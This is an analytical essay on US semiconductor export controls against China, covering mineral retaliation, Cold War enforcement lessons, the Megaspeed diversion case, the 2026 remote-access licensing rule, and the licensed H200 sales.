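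The controls did not create the policy, but they may have sped it up. Officials in Beijing already wanted domestic machines in 2015, when a factory manager who could buy better ones from California had little reason to risk using them. Once the supply from California was in doubt, the manager also had a reason to want domestic machines.

By 2026 China had missed the 2025 goal in at least one essential field, lithography, where its plants still depended on ASML's machines and maintenance. The controls have probably sped up substitution more in simpler equipment and ordinary chips, where Chinese suppliers already had products to sell, than in the hardest technologies. No study cited here measures how many years China gained or lost overall.

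### Critical minerals

Bown mentioned Chinese retaliation only in passing in his January 2023 essay. The retaliation began four months later, in May 2023, when China barred operators of key infrastructure from buying Micron's memory chips. Bown and Wang observed that this favoured Samsung and SK Hynix, and so set South Korea's interests against those of the United States. By August, China had also blocked Intel's purchase of the Israeli chipmaker Tower Semiconductor by declining to act on it.

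China's strongest measures were on raw materials. In July 2023 it announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and optical equipment. China produced 98 percent of the world's gallium in 2022. The announcement followed new Dutch export controls. CSIS's *Beyond Rare Earths* reports that observers widely saw the announcement as retaliation for the American, Japanese and Dutch measures. Wachtmeister (2025), in *China's mineral export restrictions*, reached the same conclusion about all the mineral controls of 2023 and 2024, which also covered graphite and antimony.

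The link between US chip controls and China's mineral restrictions was clearest in December 2024. The United States announced new chip controls on 2 December, and China banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States the next day (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). China imposed further mineral restrictions in February 2025 after new American tariffs, so the chip controls cannot explain all of China's restrictions.

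In November 2024 the US Geological Survey estimated that a total ban on the two metals could cost the United States about $3.4 billion in GDP, according to the Takshashila Institution's *Sand Slipping Through Fingers*. That is roughly 0.01 percent of US GDP. On 7 November 2025 China suspended the ban until 27 November 2026.

An economy-wide figure understates what a shortage can do to one industry. In his 2026 journal article *Negotiating a win-win end to the lose-lose US-China trade war*, Bown wrote that the tariffs and export restrictions of 2025 caused shortages of essential inputs that nearly forced carmakers around the world to stop production. He blamed the US and Chinese governments for trying to depend less on each other without coordinating their efforts or telling each other what they were doing. He proposed that they negotiate how to reduce their dependence.

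In his article of the previous year, *How Export Restrictions Threaten Economic Security*, Bown argued that countries had recently turned to tariffs and industrial policy, including subsidies for domestic supplies of minerals or chips, partly because they feared that foreign governments would cut them off. He concluded that even modest cooperation among countries that want to improve their security together would require them to accept limits on the export restrictions they use against each other. They could still restrict sales to China, but American threats to control exports of Dutch and Japanese machines are hard to reconcile with such limits.

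The 2026 proposal would require more of Beijing. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, says in *Chained to China* (2025) that the Chinese Communist Party has for years explicitly aimed to create chokepoints in supply chains. The commission expects China's leverage to grow if other countries do not respond. If the commission is right, China would have to negotiate away an advantage it built on purpose. It might still agree, because its own chip plants depend on foreign machines.

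## Can the controls be enforced?

Even when every supplier country agrees to a control, some firms will break it. Bown opens *The Return of Export Controls* with a Cold War case in which companies from two allied countries broke such a control.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg

In 1981 a Soviet importer used KGB agents and trading companies to approach the machine-tool business of the Japanese manufacturer Toshiba. The Soviet Union wanted equipment that could cut, grind and polish large pieces of metal into submarine propeller blades. Toshiba supplied the machines, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned defence contractor, calibrated them. The new propellers were so quiet that the US Navy could barely detect the submarines.

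The details came out only in 1987. On 1 July nine members of Congress smashed Toshiba stereos with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn, and lawmakers called for a ban on imports from both companies. Toshiba fired executives, hired lobbyists and apologised in full-page newspaper advertisements. Nearly a year later, the Japanese courts fined it $15,000, equal to about 28 seconds of its $17 billion annual revenue. One estimate put the cost of developing new ways to track the submarines at $8 billion.

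Investigators also found that Kongsberg had worked since the early 1970s with toolmakers in France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom to sell the Soviets potentially dangerous equipment. Those governments then investigated and found more offences. It seemed to Bown that few NATO members were adequately enforcing their own laws.

A joint control depends on every member enforcing it. A Soviet buyer needed just one willing seller, so strict enforcement in one country achieved little if another was lax. Bown therefore included joint enforcement in his proposal for the chip controls.

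### The penalties of 1988

The 1988 trade act let the US government punish foreign firms that broke COCOM's rules by banning their products from the American market or from government purchases. The attorney general could also sue for whatever sum the secretary of defense thought necessary to restore "the military preparedness of the United States". In a case like Toshiba's, that sum might have been $8 billion.

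Bown saw a trade-off between harsh penalties and allies' willingness to list new products. Suppose, for example, that an illegal sale earns a firm $10 million and the authorities catch one such sale in ten. The fine must exceed $100 million before the firm can expect to lose money by cheating. But the firm's government then has to worry that a fine that large, for a single breach, could cripple a major employer. It could remove that risk by vetoing the product's listing in COCOM, which would make the sale legal.

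Better detection eases the trade-off. If the authorities catch half of all illegal sales, a fine of just over $20 million is enough.

Congress also had to soften its punishment of Toshiba and Kongsberg because the US military needed their products, including Kongsberg's Penguin missiles. A threat to cut off ASML or TSMC would have the same weakness today, since American chip companies depend on both.

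### Bown's remedies for third countries

In *The Challenge of Export Controls* (June 2023), Bown discussed countries that had not joined the sanctions on Russia. Chips are often small dual-use goods inside other products. US law often forbids buyers in third countries to re-export them to Russia, but traders there can make good money by doing it anyway. Traders whose government is not part of the coalition may not understand what penalties they risk. Some governments also lack the capacity to screen such trade. Firms without legal advice may instead give up sales that are legal.

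Bown thought the World Trade Organization (WTO), which already helps developing countries simplify their border procedures, could work with the same customs officials on complying with sanctions. He also suggested subsidised legal advice, modelled on a centre in Geneva that has represented poor countries in dozens of WTO disputes. He meant these measures chiefly to spare "innocent bystanders" from American penalties, although better screening would also stop some diversion.

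Another proposal, which Bown credited to the United States, would restrain the governments that impose controls. When a country justified a control by national security, the dispute would go straight to arbitration instead of spending years in WTO litigation. The arbitrators would let the affected country "rebalance" trade. If one government blocked $1 billion of exports, for example, its partner might block a similar amount but no more. Bown expected the lost trade to discourage overuse of the national security defence and the limit to prevent escalation. The proposal would have given China a recognised right to retaliate against the chip controls. China had no such right when it retaliated the following month by announcing licence requirements for gallium and germanium exports.

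Bown developed these ideas mainly in discussing Russia. In a few sentences near the end, he asked readers to imagine similar issues with controls on sales to China.

### The Megaspeed case

The most prominent AI chip case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that sells computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. US authorities have investigated whether it diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

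The Commerce and Justice departments gave a timeline in a joint statement, reported in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and Commerce agents inspected the company's sites with Singapore's police. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

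BIS moved to add Megaspeed to the Entity List only on 23 November 2026, seventeen months after the inspections. It also listed six other entities in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. According to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion, a lower standard than proof that it took place.

A shortage of investigators may explain little of the delay. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 research note, cites reports that Commerce paused its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, then held up the listing for months although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others wanted it. President Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. Nvidia had already stopped its own sales, so the delay mattered mainly for chips Megaspeed could get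 from other sellers.

The case fits only part of Bown's account. As he described, a company in a third country could profit from Chinese demand. But Singapore hardly lacked capacity, since its officials joined the inspections and investigated possible false declarations about servers shipped through Singapore to Malaysia. Legal advice and customs training would probably have made little difference.

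Prosecutors have also pursued smuggling. *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift*, a blog post by the data centre contractor Introl, describes a federal case, made public on 8 December 2025, over $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. The case shows that large-scale smuggling happened at least once, but not what share of smuggling the authorities catch.

Bills in the Senate would have Commerce track AI chips after sale, which could raise that share. BIS already leaves much of the checking to companies. Under its newest rule, chip exporters, foreign chip factories and data centres must find out who owns their customers. This lets the agency do more with its resources, but it relies on firms to look for reasons to turn away business.

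### Rented computing power

Chinese companies can also use American chips without breaking any export control. Their position depends on how they get access:

| Route | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | Illegal | Illegal |
| Large-scale rental from a data centre abroad | Generally outside the controls | Licence needed |
| Chips bought under a BIS licence | Legal | Legal |

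BIS had left the rental of computing power outside the controls. In 2009 it advised that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company could therefore train an AI model on chips in Malaysia that it could not have imported. The rules allowed this, so better enforcement could not have prevented it. The government may dispute part of this history, since Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) notes that BIS now makes "contestable" claims about the legality of some earlier arrangements. Neither of Bown's 2023 essays discusses remote access, since both are about goods and know-how that cross borders.

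The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers need a licence if they know advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means a combined processing score above 12 million on the scale BIS uses for single chips. Nvidia's A100 scores 4,992, so about 2,400 of them would reach the limit. Data centres that work as one system count together, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by spreading a customer's work over several linked sites.

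Data centres that already served such customers on this scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. BIS will decide applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban.

BIS also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. Shipments to American companies' own facilities there are exempt if the exporter files reports.

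The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) goes further than the 1988 act, which penalised firms, by threatening whole countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions and tighter licensing. Washington writes the list alone, so these governments cannot veto a listing as COCOM's members could. But Bown's trade-off could return in another form, because US investigators need these governments' help, as they did in Singapore, and a government that reports diversion may be supplying evidence against itself.

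The same document formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, so any sales that only this rule would have stopped resulted from a policy choice.

The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The agency did not initiate it.

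### Sales that Washington allowed

On 8 December 2025, the day the smuggling case became public, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to "approved customers" in China, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff reports in *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The following month, BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips. The new policy covers chips with a processing score below 21,000, a limit more than four times the level at which the October 2022 rules could require a licence.

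The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) attached several conditions:

- Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the number shipped to American customers. If Nvidia has sold a million H200s in the United States, it may send at most 500,000 to China.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment before export.
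- The Chinese buyer must screen its customers and keep unauthorised users from renting the chips.
- The seller must show that the exports will not delay American orders.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three unnamed people, that Kessler had pressed staff to approve the sales faster.

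In November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licence records that the law normally keeps confidential. Between December 2025 and May 2026 BIS approved sales of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had applied to sell. The buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. The records mark these sales "Approved, not shipped", so they do not show how many chips arrived (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026).

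Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The company then stopped shipping them and gave no reason. By then Beijing was restricting imports of the H200 to reduce China's dependence on American technology, and about 600,000 of the chips were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong.

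These sales are legal, whatever their effect on security, but they complicate enforcement. An H200 in a Chinese data centre used to be strong evidence that someone had broken the law. Now investigators must find out whether that particular chip was sold under a licence. On the other hand, a Chinese company that can buy H200s legally has less reason to pay a smuggler for them.

Rhodium Group has estimated that if Washington takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese firms rent from American cloud companies, the United States would have seven times as much computing power in 2027 as all Chinese firms can use. If Washington instead stops smuggling, unlicensed rental and H200 sales, the ratio would be twelve to one. Assuming the same American total in both cases, strict enforcement would leave Chinese firms with about 58 percent of the computing power they would otherwise have. The estimate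 combines illegal trade with sales that Washington approved, so it does not show the effect of smuggling alone.

By 2030 the result would depend more on China's own factories. Rhodium expects that, even with strict enforcement, the American advantage would shrink to five to one if Chinese chip production grows quickly, or reach seventeen to one if it grows slowly.
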